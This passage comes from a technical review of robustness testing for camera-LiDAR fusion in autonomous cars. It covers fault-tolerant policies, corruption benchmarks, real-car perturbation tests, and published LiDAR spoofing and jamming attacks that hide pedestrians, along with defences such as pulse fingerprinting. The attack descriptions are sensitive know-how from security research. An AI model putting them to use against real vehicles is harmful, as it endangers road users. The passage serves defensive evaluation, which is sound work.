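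The blocked-sensor tests assumed that the car had already detected the fault. A LiDAR that returns false points instead of none would still send them to the policy. Sensor Dropout can prepare a policy to drive without a sensor, but another part of the system has to decide when to switch it off.

How the policy should respond to losing a sensor also depends on the vehicle. *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026) tested a flying robot that lost a camera during a run. In one real-world test, the robot stopped, turned by about 180° to point a working camera at its target, and then continued. A car on a motorway can't do this, so it needs enough overlap between its sensors to reach a safe stopping place if one fails.

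### Separate decisions and shared information

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2023) argue in *Multi-modal policy fusion for end-to-end autonomous driving* that fused features become unreliable when one sensor fails. Their system, PolicyFuser, makes an independent decision for each sensor and combines the decisions instead of the features. This is late fusion applied to driving policies, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses.

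Driving decisions are also harder to combine than detections. Suppose a box lies in the road, and the camera policy plans to pass 2 m to its left while the LiDAR policy plans to pass 2 m to its right. Both plans are safe, but a system that averaged them would hit the box. A policy that uses only LiDAR cannot make every decision, because LiDAR does not record the colour of a traffic light.

Zhou and colleagues instead try to align the camera and LiDAR features that describe what both sensors can detect, such as the shape and position of a vehicle. Their policy, P-CSG, predicts a top-down map of the road from the camera features and a front view of the scene from the LiDAR features. Both outputs have only four classes, including the drivable area and the objects on it. A further loss makes the two sets of features more similar when they come from the same moment and less similar when they do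 not. Information that only one sensor has, such as the colour of a traffic light, stays in a separate part of the network.

P-CSG also adds penalties to the imitation loss for running a red light, ignoring a stop sign and taking a bend too fast. Without them, the loss penalises a half-metre error equally wherever it happens. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the policy's driving score was 8.5% higher than the baselines' on one set of routes and 2.0% higher on another.

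The team then attacked the policy with the one-step gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues and with dots placed over the camera image. They report that P-CSG was substantially more robust than the other policies and describe it as more cautious. Caution may explain part of the gain, since a slower car has more time to recover from a bad image even if its perception is no better. The one-step attack is also weaker than the repeated version that Wang and colleagues used on fusion detectors. A carmaker would need to test P-CSG against the stronger attack and let the attacker target the LiDAR too.

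### Predicting trouble from noisy LiDAR

Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested whether a forecast of danger helps a policy drive safely. After each simulated drive, their software labels each moment before a crash or departure from the road with the number of steps left until it happened. A second network learns to predict this number, up to 60 steps ahead, by giving a probability for each of 30 two-step intervals. The policy receives these probabilities, which the researchers call predictive safety representations, along with the normal sensor input.

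The team added the forecast to five reinforcement-learning algorithms and tested each on 1,000 scenarios from a Waymo dataset and 1,000 from nuPlan, another public driving dataset. The results were mixed. With the PPO-Lagrangian algorithm, the share of successful drives on the Waymo scenarios rose from 81% to 90% and the average safety cost fell from 2.03 to 1.54. With Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the safety cost fell from 2.00 to 1.52, but the success rate also fell, from 88% to 82%. On nuPlan, a third algorithm succeeded more often with the forecast, but its safety cost rose from 2.49 to 5.17.

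The noise test used 500 Waymo scenarios at each noise level. CPO's safety cost rose from about 2 to more than 10 even at fairly low noise. With the forecast, the cost stayed below 3 at every level tested. An extra cost of 8 means about four more steps per drive in which the car was in a collision or off the road.

The LiDAR input in these tests was 120 simulated readings with a range of 50 m, which the software scaled to between 0 and 1. If the readings are distances, a noise level of 0.01 corresponds to an error of about 0.5 m, or 25 times the 2 cm accuracy of the nuScenes LiDAR. The errors are therefore large, but they are of a mild kind because they vary independently between readings, unlike the effects of fog. Keswani and Bhattacharyya acknowledge that they still need to test more realistic corruption. The forecast takes an average of 52 ms to compute, during which a car at 60 km/h travels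 0.9 m.

### Weighting sensors by uncertainty

If a sensor's network also estimates its own error, the software can rely more on whichever sensor has the smaller one. The standard rule for combining two independent estimates x₁ and x₂, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, is

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose a pedestrian is 40 m away and the LiDAR measures 40 m with σ = 2 m. A film of water on the camera causes its network to estimate 60 m, but because the image is degraded, the network also outputs a larger uncertainty, σ = 20 m. The LiDAR then has 100 times the camera's weight, and the combined estimate is 40.2 m.

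If the camera's network outputs the same wrong distance but with σ = 1 m, the camera has four times the LiDAR's weight and the combined estimate is 56 m. On a wet road at 60 km/h the car needs 43 m to stop, so the software calculates that the car has 13 m to spare when it actually has 3 m less than it needs.

The rule also gives the combined estimate a standard deviation of only 0.9 m, calculated from σ₁ and σ₂ alone, regardless of the 20 m between the readings. A separate check would catch the conflict, since two sensors with these stated errors should rarely differ by more than about 5 m. The check cannot identify the faulty sensor, but a detected conflict is a reason to brake early.

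In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) weight each region of the camera and LiDAR data separately. If mud splashes the camera, the model gives less weight to the dirty part of the image and keeps using the rest.

They train the uncertainty estimate by damaging the data on purpose. Their software applies eight kinds of camera damage, including blur, darkness and mud, and five kinds of LiDAR damage, including lost points and a blocked wedge of the view. It records the severity M of the damage at each pixel, from 0 to 1. The network learns to match the target

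log V_damaged = log V_clean + αM

where V is its uncertainty. With α = 3, as for most of the outputs, a destroyed pixel should have about 20 times its normal uncertainty. The software then multiplies each region's features by e^(−ηV), where the network learns η during training. If η were 0.1, a region with V = 1 would keep 90% of its strength and one with V = 20 would keep 14%. A second weight divides trust between the whole camera and the whole LiDAR, and never falls below 0.15 for either.

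The team tested the policy in CARLA on Longest6, a set of 36 routes that average 1.5 km. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each collision or broken traffic rule. TransFuser, the strongest of the older policies in the comparison, passes information between its camera and LiDAR networks at several stages but does not estimate the quality of the input.

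| Damage | TransFuser, driving score | Variance-guided fusion, driving score | Variance-guided fusion, infraction multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 | 0.51 |
| LiDAR | 36.4 | 44.9 | 0.53 |
| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 | 0.47 |

The improvement is probably real, though each figure averages only three runs, which varied by 5 to 7 points. The gains for camera damage and LiDAR damage are slightly less than twice their standard errors, and the gain when both were damaged is about 2.6 times its standard error. The comparison omits undamaged sensors, so it does not show how much of the original performance the method preserves. Even the better policy was far from safe. If each infraction multiplied the score by 0.7, a multiplier of 0.5 would mean about two infractions on a 1.5 km route.

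Complete loss of the camera signal raised the estimated uncertainty by a factor of 37.5, but a shift in colour raised it by a factor of only 1.1. The colour shift was mild and may not affect the driving much. The larger problem is that the trust weights react far less to camera faults than to LiDAR faults. Complete signal loss lowered the weight by 0.47 for the LiDAR and by only 0.11 for the camera. When the researchers damaged both sensors at once, the LiDAR's weight fell steeply and the camera's rose, even though the camera was also getting worse.

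Tao and colleagues also describe how the network can assign the lowest possible uncertainty to a badly damaged sensor, as in the example of the wet camera. The network rescales data at one step using stored averages. If training updates these averages on a mixture of clean and damaged data, they fit neither, and severe damage can push the uncertainty to its minimum across the whole frame. The team prevented this by freezing the averages before mixing in damaged data. They still recommend an external sensor-health signal or a fallback policy for complete signal loss, because the network can then no longer identify which regions are reliable.

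An attacker could try to cause the same failure deliberately, by choosing a perturbation that changes the path and keeps the estimated uncertainty low.

### Reading simulator scores

A simulator can repeat the same route with the same traffic and change only the sensor fault or the fusion method, which is almost impossible on a real road. Tao and colleagues compared policies this way, giving them all the same training data and basic networks, so their result is good evidence that weighting by uncertainty helps in CARLA under the faults they programmed. The tests used new routes and some more severe faults, but the same 13 kinds of damage as in training, and real mud or fog may look different.

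A single score can also hide differences in how policies drive. *Penalty-Based Imitation Learning With Cross Semantics Generation Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, by Zhou, Sui and colleagues, lists results for an earlier version of P-CSG on another set of CARLA routes. That version and a simple late-fusion policy both had an infraction multiplier of 0.61, but P-CSG completed 94% of the route and the late-fusion policy 60%. Comparing only the infraction scores would miss this difference. A policy that stops in the road whenever an image is dark can also keep a good infraction score, even though it is useless.

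A driving score also does not give a crash rate. The three runs of Longest6 cover about 160 km for each type of damage, while the specimen requirement allows one collision from a missed pedestrian in 100 million km. Simulated routes contain more hazards per kilometre than ordinary roads, and converting a score into a crash rate would require knowing how much more often each hazard occurs. VISTA's agreement with the Lexus tests supports using a simulator to rank policies for lane keeping, but the policies in those tests did not have to brake for anyone.

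The policies above are also small compared with newer end-to-end planners and vision-language driving models, which combine images with a network trained on text. Wider training may help these larger models recognise a scene through a dirty lens, or it may lead them to fill in a plausible road that is not there. Some generative planners propose several paths and choose between them with a scoring head, a small network at the end of the model. The scoring head gives attackers another target, which is the subject of *Off the Rails* (2026). *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers input changes that people would not notice. A carmaker considering one of these models should ask for closed-loop results on the same routes with each sensor working, damaged and switched off, and check whether the model's reported confidence falls when its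 driving gets worse.

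## Testing against noise, weather and faults

Test drives cannot cover every kind of fog, mud and hardware fault, so engineers deliberately corrupt sensor data, run the system on it and measure how much worse it performs.

### Drawing up the tests

The conditions to test come from the operational design domain. For the driverless city car in the specimen requirement, these include rain, fog and low sun. Any car is also exposed to dirt, knocks and faults. Each condition needs a severity scale in physical units so that the degraded camera and LiDAR data represent the same moment. The levels in this table are illustrative.

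| Condition | Camera data | LiDAR data | Severity levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Less contrast | Weaker echoes, false points nearby | Visibility of 200, 100 and 40 m |
| Rain | Streaks, drops on the lens | Missing and false points | 5, 10 and 25 mm an hour |
| Low sun ahead | Saturated pixels, haze | More noise, shorter range | Sun at 20°, 10° and 5° |
| Dirt | Part of the image blocked | Part of the scan blocked | 5%, 20% and 50% of the window |
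| Knock | Camera turned | LiDAR turned | 0.25°, 0.5° and 1° |
| Late data | Old image | Old scan | 1, 3 and 10 frames |

The test then has four steps:

1. Run undamaged recordings through the finished software and save the results.
2. Damage the same recordings in one way at a time, at each severity, and run them through the same software without retraining it.
3. Damage both sensors together wherever one cause would affect both.
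4. Repeat the worst cases and a sample of the mild ones in closed loop, first in a simulator and then on a car.

In the second step, Dong, Thakkar and colleagues damaged all six camera images while leaving the LiDAR data clean, then did the reverse, so any drop in the score came from damage to only one type of sensor data.

### Measuring the loss

Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, use the relative corruption error (RCE), the share of its clean score that a detector loses:

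RCE = (AP_clean − AP_damaged) / AP_clean

In simulated fog, the mean average precision (mAP) of the LiDAR detector CenterPoint on nuScenes fell from 59.28% to 43.78%, a relative loss of 26%.

In fog, the fusion detector BEVFusion fell from 68.45% to 54.10%, and the camera detector BEVFormer fell from 41.65% to 32.76%. Both lost 21% of their clear-air scores, but BEVFusion in fog still scored well above BEVFormer in clear air. Testers should therefore report the degraded score alongside the relative loss.

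Neither number can replace the requirement's limit on misses. If the share of pedestrians that a system finds in time falls from 99.999% to 99.99%, the relative loss is less than 0.01%, but it misses ten times as many people.

### What the benchmarks found

Dong, Kang and colleagues made three test sets, KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, by corrupting the validation data of the corresponding public datasets. They defined 27 corruptions, each with five levels of severity, covering weather, sensor faults, motion, unusual objects and misalignment. They tested 24 detectors in all. Newer detectors score higher, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still used the test sets in 2026.

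The table gives relative losses on nuScenes-C for the most accurate detector of each kind. The losses are calculated from the published scores and averaged over the severity levels.

| Damage | Cameras (BEVFormer) | LiDAR (CenterPoint) | Both (BEVFusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 86% | 6% | 8% |
| Rain | 40% | 5% | 3% |
| Fog | 21% | 26% | 21% |
| Strong sunlight | 0% | 9% | 6% |
| Fast-moving objects | 51% | 25% | 25% |
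| Narrowed LiDAR view | – | 65% | 60% |
| Motion-correction errors | – | 81% | 60% |
| All corruptions tested | 45% | 16% | 11% |

A car moves while its LiDAR scans, so motion correction software shifts the points to where they would be if the car had stood still. Small errors in the estimated movement distort the whole point cloud, and they harmed CenterPoint's performance more than any weather did.

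Dong, Kang and colleagues conclude that reliable detection needs either LiDAR or much more robust camera detectors. The weather results are weak evidence for this. The team simulated weather with physical models for LiDAR but with image effects for cameras, so the same severity level may not represent the same snowfall. The sunlight result is also odd, because BEVFormer's score did not drop even though low sun is one of the worst conditions for a real camera. The last row is only a rough comparison, since the team tested each kind of detector on a different set of corruptions.

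The choice of dataset can affect results as much as the weather does. Simulated snow reduced the LiDAR detector PointPillars' score for cars by 53% on KITTI-C, but its mAP by only 0.4% on nuScenes-C. The team attributes the difference to training, since nuScenes includes bad weather. KITTI's stricter matching rule may also contribute.

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, Yu and colleagues based their benchmark on seven faults they had seen on working vehicles, including a narrowed LiDAR view, blocked lenses, missing images and a sensor that keeps sending an old frame. To simulate dirt, they sprayed mud on a transparent film, photographed it against a white background, and pasted the spots onto the dataset's images.

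On a damaged version of nuScenes, BEVFusion's mAP fell from 67.9% to 34.4% when LiDAR frames froze, and to 21.1% when the LiDAR's field of view narrowed. None of the camera faults took it below 65.3%, but this is only partly reassuring, because BEVFusion was probably gaining little from its cameras in the first place.

Later benchmarks cover more combinations. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) provides a tool that applies several kinds of damage to nuScenes at several severities. *MSC-Bench* (2025) uses 16 kinds of damage to test six object detectors and four road-mapping systems. Faults affecting both sensors at once were particularly harmful, and snow was especially harmful to mapping because it hid the features that mapping depends on. In *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026), every fusion detector tested lost more accuracy from damaged LiDAR data than from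 damaged images.

Much of the recent improvement in nuScenes-C scores comes from better detectors in general. *MambaFusion* reports a lead of 7.2 points over BEVFusion on corrupted data, but its clean score of 74.9% is already about 6.5 points higher than BEVFusion's in the 2023 study. It keeps at least 99% of its accuracy when LiDAR points are missing or another LiDAR interferes. BEVFusion kept 97% to 99% in the same tests, so these corruptions are now too mild to separate good detectors. In snow, *MambaFusion* was 1.9 points behind *RoboFusion* (2024), an older detector.

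*GraphWorld* (2026) applies the same weather to a planner. The collision rate for its planned paths roughly doubled, from 0.08 on clean data to 0.16 or 0.17 in simulated snow, rain and fog. Another planner, SparseDrive, reached 0.30 to 0.36. Both planners were tested in open loop.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) points out that papers differ in how they corrupt the data, which severity levels they use and which software they score with, and it relies on its own reruns of the baselines. Scores differ even on clean nuScenes data, where PointPillars has an mAP of 27.7% in the study by Dong, Kang and colleagues but 35.1% in the BEVFusion paper by Liang and colleagues. A carmaker should therefore run all candidates on one test set of its own.

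### Closed loop in a simulator

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, injected 16 camera faults and eight LiDAR faults into Apollo in a simulator. For each fault, they generated 100 traffic scenarios and ran each with and without the fault. They counted a violation only if the car drove safely in the same scenario without the fault. Violations included collisions, blocking other road users, speeding, running a red light and failing to arrive.

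A genetic algorithm chose the settings of each fault, such as the size and position of the mud spots. It kept the settings that brought the car closest to a collision or pushed it farthest off its normal path, then mixed and altered them to produce the next set. Randomly chosen settings caused fewer violations.

Tilting the LiDAR caused an average of 95 violations per 100 scenarios, while tilting the camera caused 0.6. A broken camera lens caused 34, and the mildest LiDAR fault, noise from a faulty circuit, caused 51. Apollo takes obstacle positions mainly from LiDAR, so a tilted LiDAR puts obstacles in the wrong place and the camera cannot correct the error. The camera matters more for traffic lights. When a colour fault gave the image a red tint, Apollo mistook green lights for red and stopped at the junction. A yellow tint made it mistake yellow lights for green.

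The algorithm searched for harmful settings, so these counts are not failure rates for ordinary driving. They also depend on how large a tilt the team allowed, and the same tilt may not be equally likely for a camera and a LiDAR.

The team then tried to reproduce some of the violations on a real car running Apollo. They covered the lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, moved the LiDAR and shone a powerful torch at both sensors, using cardboard boxes in place of people and vehicles. On average, 60% of the blocked-lens cases failed again on the car, as did 82% of the tilted-LiDAR cases and 92% of the strong-light cases. The simulator was therefore usually right when it predicted a failure. The team selected only cases that had failed in simulation, so the experiment does not measure how often the simulator misses a fault that would cause a crash on the road.

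### The 2026 tests on a real car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested both mild and severe damage to sensor data. They applied 41 kinds to camera images and 31 to LiDAR data, first on recordings and then in a Volkswagen Passat on a public street. The street was 450 m long, with three curves, parked cars and no lane markings, and the car drove at 20 km/h.

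One of the two driving systems tested was a small neural network that steered from camera images alone. The other was Autoware Mini, which groups closely spaced LiDAR points into obstacles and then plans a path around them.

In the recorded test, the team measured how much the damage changed the camera network's steering commands and how many of the LiDAR system's normal detections remained. They next ran the damaging software on the car's own computers, where it had to finish within 33 ms for an image and 200 ms for a LiDAR scan. Slower software would delay the data, and the test would then partly measure that delay. Two published snow simulations took 22 and 36 seconds per scan, so the team wrote simpler versions that ran within the limit.

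In the road tests, the software corrupted the live sensor data while the car drove. The team started with the highest severity and tried lower ones only if the car failed. The results often differed sharply from those from recorded data.

| Damage | On recordings | On the car |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: filter that keeps only fine detail | Average squared steering error of 0.10 | Collision at the highest severity, after 96% of the route |
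| Camera: raindrops | Average squared steering error of 0.80 | Finished at the highest severity |
| LiDAR: points removed at random | 74% of detections kept | Finished at the highest severity |
| LiDAR: whole beams removed | 75% of detections kept | Collisions at two of three severities |
| LiDAR: uniform noise in point positions | 94% of detections kept | Collision at one severity, after 10% of the route |

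Lambertenghi and colleagues measured the overall agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. For the camera system, steering error on recordings correlated with failure rate on the car at 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.64). For the LiDAR system, lost detections correlated with failure rate at 0.40 (0.16 to 0.61).

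Offline error predicted failure on the car only moderately well, and it predicted the most dangerous cases less well. None of the five camera cases with the largest steering errors on recordings was among the five with the highest failure rates on the car. For LiDAR, two cases were in both groups. A tester who takes only the worst offline cases to the track will miss some of the damage that causes crashes.

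Brief gaps in detection, which an average over frames hides, may explain part of the mismatch. In the LiDAR runs that the car completed, the system detected at least 94% of vehicles within 5 m on average. However, the team saw parked cars drop out of the detections and reappear from one frame to the next, which can keep a planner from settling on a path.

The 119 runs on the car covered each combination of damage and severity about once, so chance may have decided some of the results. The experiment also can't show whether cameras or LiDAR withstand damage better, because the two systems differed in software as well as sensors.

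The team also retrained the camera network on a mixture of clean and artificially damaged images. They then drove with each version three times in each of four conditions: on a wet road, with mud on the windscreen, with raindrops, and into the sun. The retrained network finished all 12 runs, while the original finished one. This is strong evidence that training on artificially damaged images can prepare a network for real damage, even when the two do not look much alike. However, Dong, Kang and colleagues had found that several ways of altering the training data hardly helped their detectors.

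Twelve successful runs cannot show that a car is safe, because a system that failed in 22% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 12. Both versions had also trained on the street where they were tested, though in a different season.

### Simulated fog and familiar damage

Lambertenghi and colleagues applied three fog simulations to the same LiDAR recording. At the most harmful severity, the system kept 87% of its detections with the first simulation, 73% with the second and 52% with the third. Only the third was fast enough to use on the car, where it caused a collision at every severity. A carmaker could therefore reach very different conclusions about the same system depending on which simulation it used.

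The third simulation deletes points at random. A point at distance d survives with probability

P = e^(−αd)

where a larger α means thicker fog. If P is 30% at the distance of a pedestrian with 100 points, about 30 points remain, spread over her whole body. Real fog is more selective and hides dark objects long before reflective ones, as in the fog-chamber tests by Li and colleagues. Random deletion may therefore leave a usable outline of a person in a dark coat whom a real LiDAR would miss.

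Dong, Kang and colleagues report that detectors performed consistently on their simulated weather and on recordings of real bad weather. That may be enough for comparing detectors, but setting a safe speed in fog also requires the simulation to give the right detection range at each visibility, which needs real measurements. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes one source, the DENSE dataset from northern Europe, which includes real fog with visibility of 20 to 100 m and 1,500 samples from a fog chamber.

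A detector trained on simulated fog may learn the simulation's pattern of missing points instead of learning to cope with fog. According to *RoboFusion*, Dong, Kang and colleagues corrupted the validation data but not the training data. Their test is easier for a detector trained on the same corruptions. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) lists results for each pairing of training noise and test corruption, so readers can check whether a network copes only with the noise it was trained on. A carmaker can check this too by leaving some kinds of corruption out of training and testing on them, then running a final test with real mud, rain and fog.

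### Separating the sensor from the algorithm

To separate a sensor's contribution from the algorithm's, a tester needs at least four results, from two sensors each tested with the same two algorithms. Dong, Kang and colleagues published such results, if damaged LiDAR data can stand in for a worse LiDAR.

| Detector | Clean LiDAR data | Noisy LiDAR data | Narrowed LiDAR view |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 27.7% | 19.4% | 8.9% |
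| CenterPoint | 59.3% | 45.8% | 20.8% |

The noise here is random (Gaussian) error in the position of each point. Removing it raised the score by 8.3 points with the PointPillars algorithm and by 13.5 with CenterPoint. Switching from PointPillars to CenterPoint raised the score by 26.4 points on noisy data and by 31.6 on clean data. CenterPoint scored 18 points higher on noisy data than PointPillars did on clean data.

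With the narrowed view, CenterPoint scored 20.8%, less than PointPillars with a full view, because neither detector can recover objects in directions from which the LiDAR receives no returns.

The sensor's share of an improvement depends on whether engineers improve the sensor or the detector first. Going from PointPillars with noisy data to CenterPoint with clean data adds 39.9 points. The cleaner data accounts for 21% of that gain if the sensor comes first and 34% if the detector does. With the narrowed view, the two figures are 37% and 76%. A supplier who quotes a single percentage has assumed one order, so a buyer should ask for the scores of all four combinations of detector and data.

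BEVFusion, which adds cameras to LiDAR, scored 27.2% with the same narrowed LiDAR view, although its six cameras still covered every direction. BEVFormer scored 41.7% using cameras alone, so the images contained enough information for a much better result, and the main weakness here was in the fusion algorithm. BEVFormer also uses earlier frames, which may explain part of the gap. Yu and colleagues propose a sensible minimum standard, that a fused detector should never do worse than one using only the sensor that still works.

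A carmaker choosing between a 32-beam and a 128-beam LiDAR can mount both on one car, record the same drives and test two detectors on the data. It should train each detector separately for each LiDAR, because a detector trained only on dense point clouds would make the sparser LiDAR look worse than it is. For each of the four combinations, it should report the share of pedestrians without a confirmed track by 43 m and the number of collisions in closed-loop tests. If the 128-beam unit reduces misses with both detectors, the 32-beam unit was recording too little. If it helps neither detector, the carmaker should spend the money on software instead.

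## Testing against attacks on LiDAR

Fog and mud damage LiDAR data regardless of where people are standing, but an attacker can choose to corrupt only the part of a scan that contains a pedestrian, or add a false car to an otherwise normal scan. A tester therefore has to find out what an attacker can do to a particular LiDAR before deciding which damage to simulate.

### False echoes and lost echoes

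A pulsed LiDAR treats any light of the right wavelength that arrives while its receiver is active as a possible echo of its own pulse. Spoofing exploits this by sending false pulses. A false pulse that arrives 133 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires produces a point 20 m away, even if nothing is there.

An injection attack builds a false object out of spoofed points. A convincing fake car takes a hundred or more points, each with the right delay and direction, so the attacker has to predict when the LiDAR will fire and where it will be pointing. The targeted vehicle may then brake hard on an empty road.

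A removal attack can work with much less precision, because the attacker only has to spoil the distance measurement. One method, often called jamming, floods the receiver with pulses so that the LiDAR picks one of them instead of the real echo. The pedestrian's points then land at random distances or disappear. The real echo still reaches the sensor, and some newer defences try to recover it.

The earliest demonstrations, described in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), relayed a LiDAR's own pulses back to it. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues point out in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023) that a relay cannot place a false object closer than the attacker or in a different direction. The table combines their account of earlier work with a comparison by Sato and colleagues, who ran road tests in 2025 with much the same team.

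| Year | Demonstration | Target's top speed | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | False points from relayed pulses | Stationary | 1 m |
| 2017 | About 10 chosen points; a metal plate hidden for under 4 seconds | Stationary | 5 m |
| 2020 | About 200 chosen points | Stationary | 5 m |
| 2023 | Real objects hidden | 5 km/h | 10 m |
| 2023 | More than 6,000 chosen points; tests on nine LiDAR models | Stationary | 10 m |
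| 2025 | A pedestrian hidden and a false wall injected | 60 km/h | 110 m |

Nearly all the early results came from one LiDAR, the VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues later tested nine models and could inject a precisely chosen shape only on the VLP-16, although Cao and colleagues had expected their attack to work on higher-resolution LiDARs of similar design. Jamming, which can remove real objects from the LiDAR's view, also worked on newer models. A carmaker using a recent LiDAR should therefore worry more about hidden objects than about detailed false ones.

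### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

Sato and colleagues set up their attack beside a private test road, 10 m from a standing pedestrian. A person drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR towards them at six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each speed. The team tested two recent LiDARs, the Livox Horizon and the Hesai AT128. The AT128 has pulse fingerprinting, a feature that checks whether an echo comes from the LiDAR's own laser, so the team had to modify the attack for it.

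In the team's main result, the attack removed the pedestrian from the Livox LiDAR's data at least 96% of the time as the car approached at 60 km/h, until it was 20 m from her. The table shows the share of readings in which the detector missed her, counting each successful attack as a miss.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox, no attack | Livox, attack at 60 km/h | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack at 60 km/h |
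|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

The attack clearly caused the misses with the Livox LiDAR, since without the attack the detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 m. The team chose 20 m because it is the braking distance at 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. With the half-second reaction and firm dry-road braking assumed earlier, a car at that speed that first detected someone in its path at 20 m would still hit them at about 42 km/h.

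The AT128 results are harder to interpret because, between 20 and 30 m, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it. The attack therefore had no measurable effect at that distance, although its success rate was between 40% and 50% at all six speeds. Without the miss rate for comparison, that success rate would have made the attack look half effective. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in success rate mainly to their equipment, which sometimes failed to detect the LiDAR's light and so did not fire.

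The samples are also small. If the LiDAR scans ten times a second, four runs at 60 km/h give about 24 scans in each 10 m band. The 96% figure may therefore mean that the detector found the pedestrian in one scan out of about 24.

Sato and colleagues found that an attack apparently has to remove at least 95% of a pedestrian's points to hide the pedestrian completely. At 50 m, the finer of the two LiDARs in the requirement section records about 112 points on an adult, so 6 remaining points might be enough for a detection. A defence that preserves only some of the points is therefore still worthwhile.

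The team tested injection on the VLP-32c, an older 32-beam LiDAR with a predictable firing pattern. They projected a false wall ahead of a car travelling at 60 km/h. The wall averaged 248 points at 50 to 60 m and 1,016 points at 20 to 30 m. A wall does not need the precise shape of a car or a person, which may be why this attack worked on a LiDAR other than the VLP-16.

### The crash test was much slower

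In the 60 km/h tests, no driving software acted on the detections. Sato and colleagues ran a separate test with software in control, using a small driverless vehicle with a VLP-32c LiDAR and Autoware.ai, an early version of Autoware. They limited its speed to 5 km/h for removal attacks to avoid damage, and to 15 km/h for injection attacks because that was the fastest the site allowed.

Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car the size of an SUV. During the removal attack, it drove into the inflatable car. During the injection attack, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued.

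At 5 km/h, a vehicle braking at 6 m/s² stops in about 16 cm, so the collision shows that the software did not detect the obstacle until far too late. The slow test was in one respect harder for the attacker, who had to sustain the attack for the five seconds the vehicle took to cover the last 7 m. A car at 60 km/h goes from 43 m to 20 m in only 1.4 seconds, although its LiDAR is harder to track at that speed.

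Together the two experiments make a serious collision at road speed plausible, but neither demonstrates one. The vehicle that crashed had an older LiDAR and a simple detector that groups nearby points. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that a robotaxi may also have unpublished countermeasures. Before publishing their results, they informed companies that use LiDAR in automated cars.

### Timing randomization and pulse fingerprinting

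Many recent LiDARs have features that stop them from picking up each other's pulses, and these also protect against some attacks. One is timing randomization, which changes the moment of each pulse unpredictably. If an attacker's guess of that moment is wrong by up to 100 nanoseconds, the false points scatter over 15 m instead of forming the shape of a car. Timing randomization therefore blocks attacks that depend on knowing exactly when the LiDAR fires, including most injection attacks. It does not stop jamming, because some false pulses will arrive whenever the LiDAR is detecting light.

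Pulse fingerprinting addresses jamming more directly. For each measurement, the LiDAR sends two pulses separated by a varying interval and accepts an echo only if it has the same interval. On the Hesai XT32, Sato and colleagues measured intervals between 250 and 450 nanoseconds. Ordinary jamming removed at most about 20% of the points from the XT32 and the AT128, but it completely defeated the fingerprinting on a third LiDAR, the Livox Mid-360.

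The weakness is that a flood of pulses contains many pairs, and some may have the right interval by chance. Suppose a random pair has a probability p of passing the check and n pairs arrive during one measurement. The probability that at least one passes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 10% and n is 30, P is 96%. If a stricter check cuts p to 1%, P falls to 26%.

Sato and colleagues' modified attack uses rough knowledge of the LiDAR's scan timing to concentrate on the target. Indoors, it removed 100% of the AT128's points and 96% of the XT32's within a 20° sector. When they widened the sector to 60°, the AT128 still lost 90% but the XT32 lost only 38%, so two LiDARs with the same feature on their data sheets can differ greatly in how well they withstand an attack. Outdoors, with the XT32 stationary 12 m from a parked car, the attack hid the car 98% of the time for 15 seconds.

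A longer sequence of pulses would be harder to match by chance, but eye-safety rules limit how much laser light a LiDAR may emit in a given time. If the maker doubles the number of pulses from two to four, each can have only half the energy. In clear air, the range of a single pulse then falls to about 71% of what it was, for example from 71 m to 50 m on a dark target. Combining the echoes can recover some of this loss. Sato and colleagues consider simple fingerprints almost unavoidable for this reason, but they urge makers to vary the timing and the intervals as widely as possible.

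### Defences inside the sensor

A fingerprint can carry more information without more pulses. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, vary both the interval Δt between the two pulses and the ratio r of their strengths. Their chip is meant to accept a pair of echoes with measured values Δt′ and r′ only if

|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε

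where τ and ε are the permitted errors. Distance and a dark surface weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio survives the trip to the object and back as long as the receiver is not saturated. An attacker now has to match two random values instead of one.

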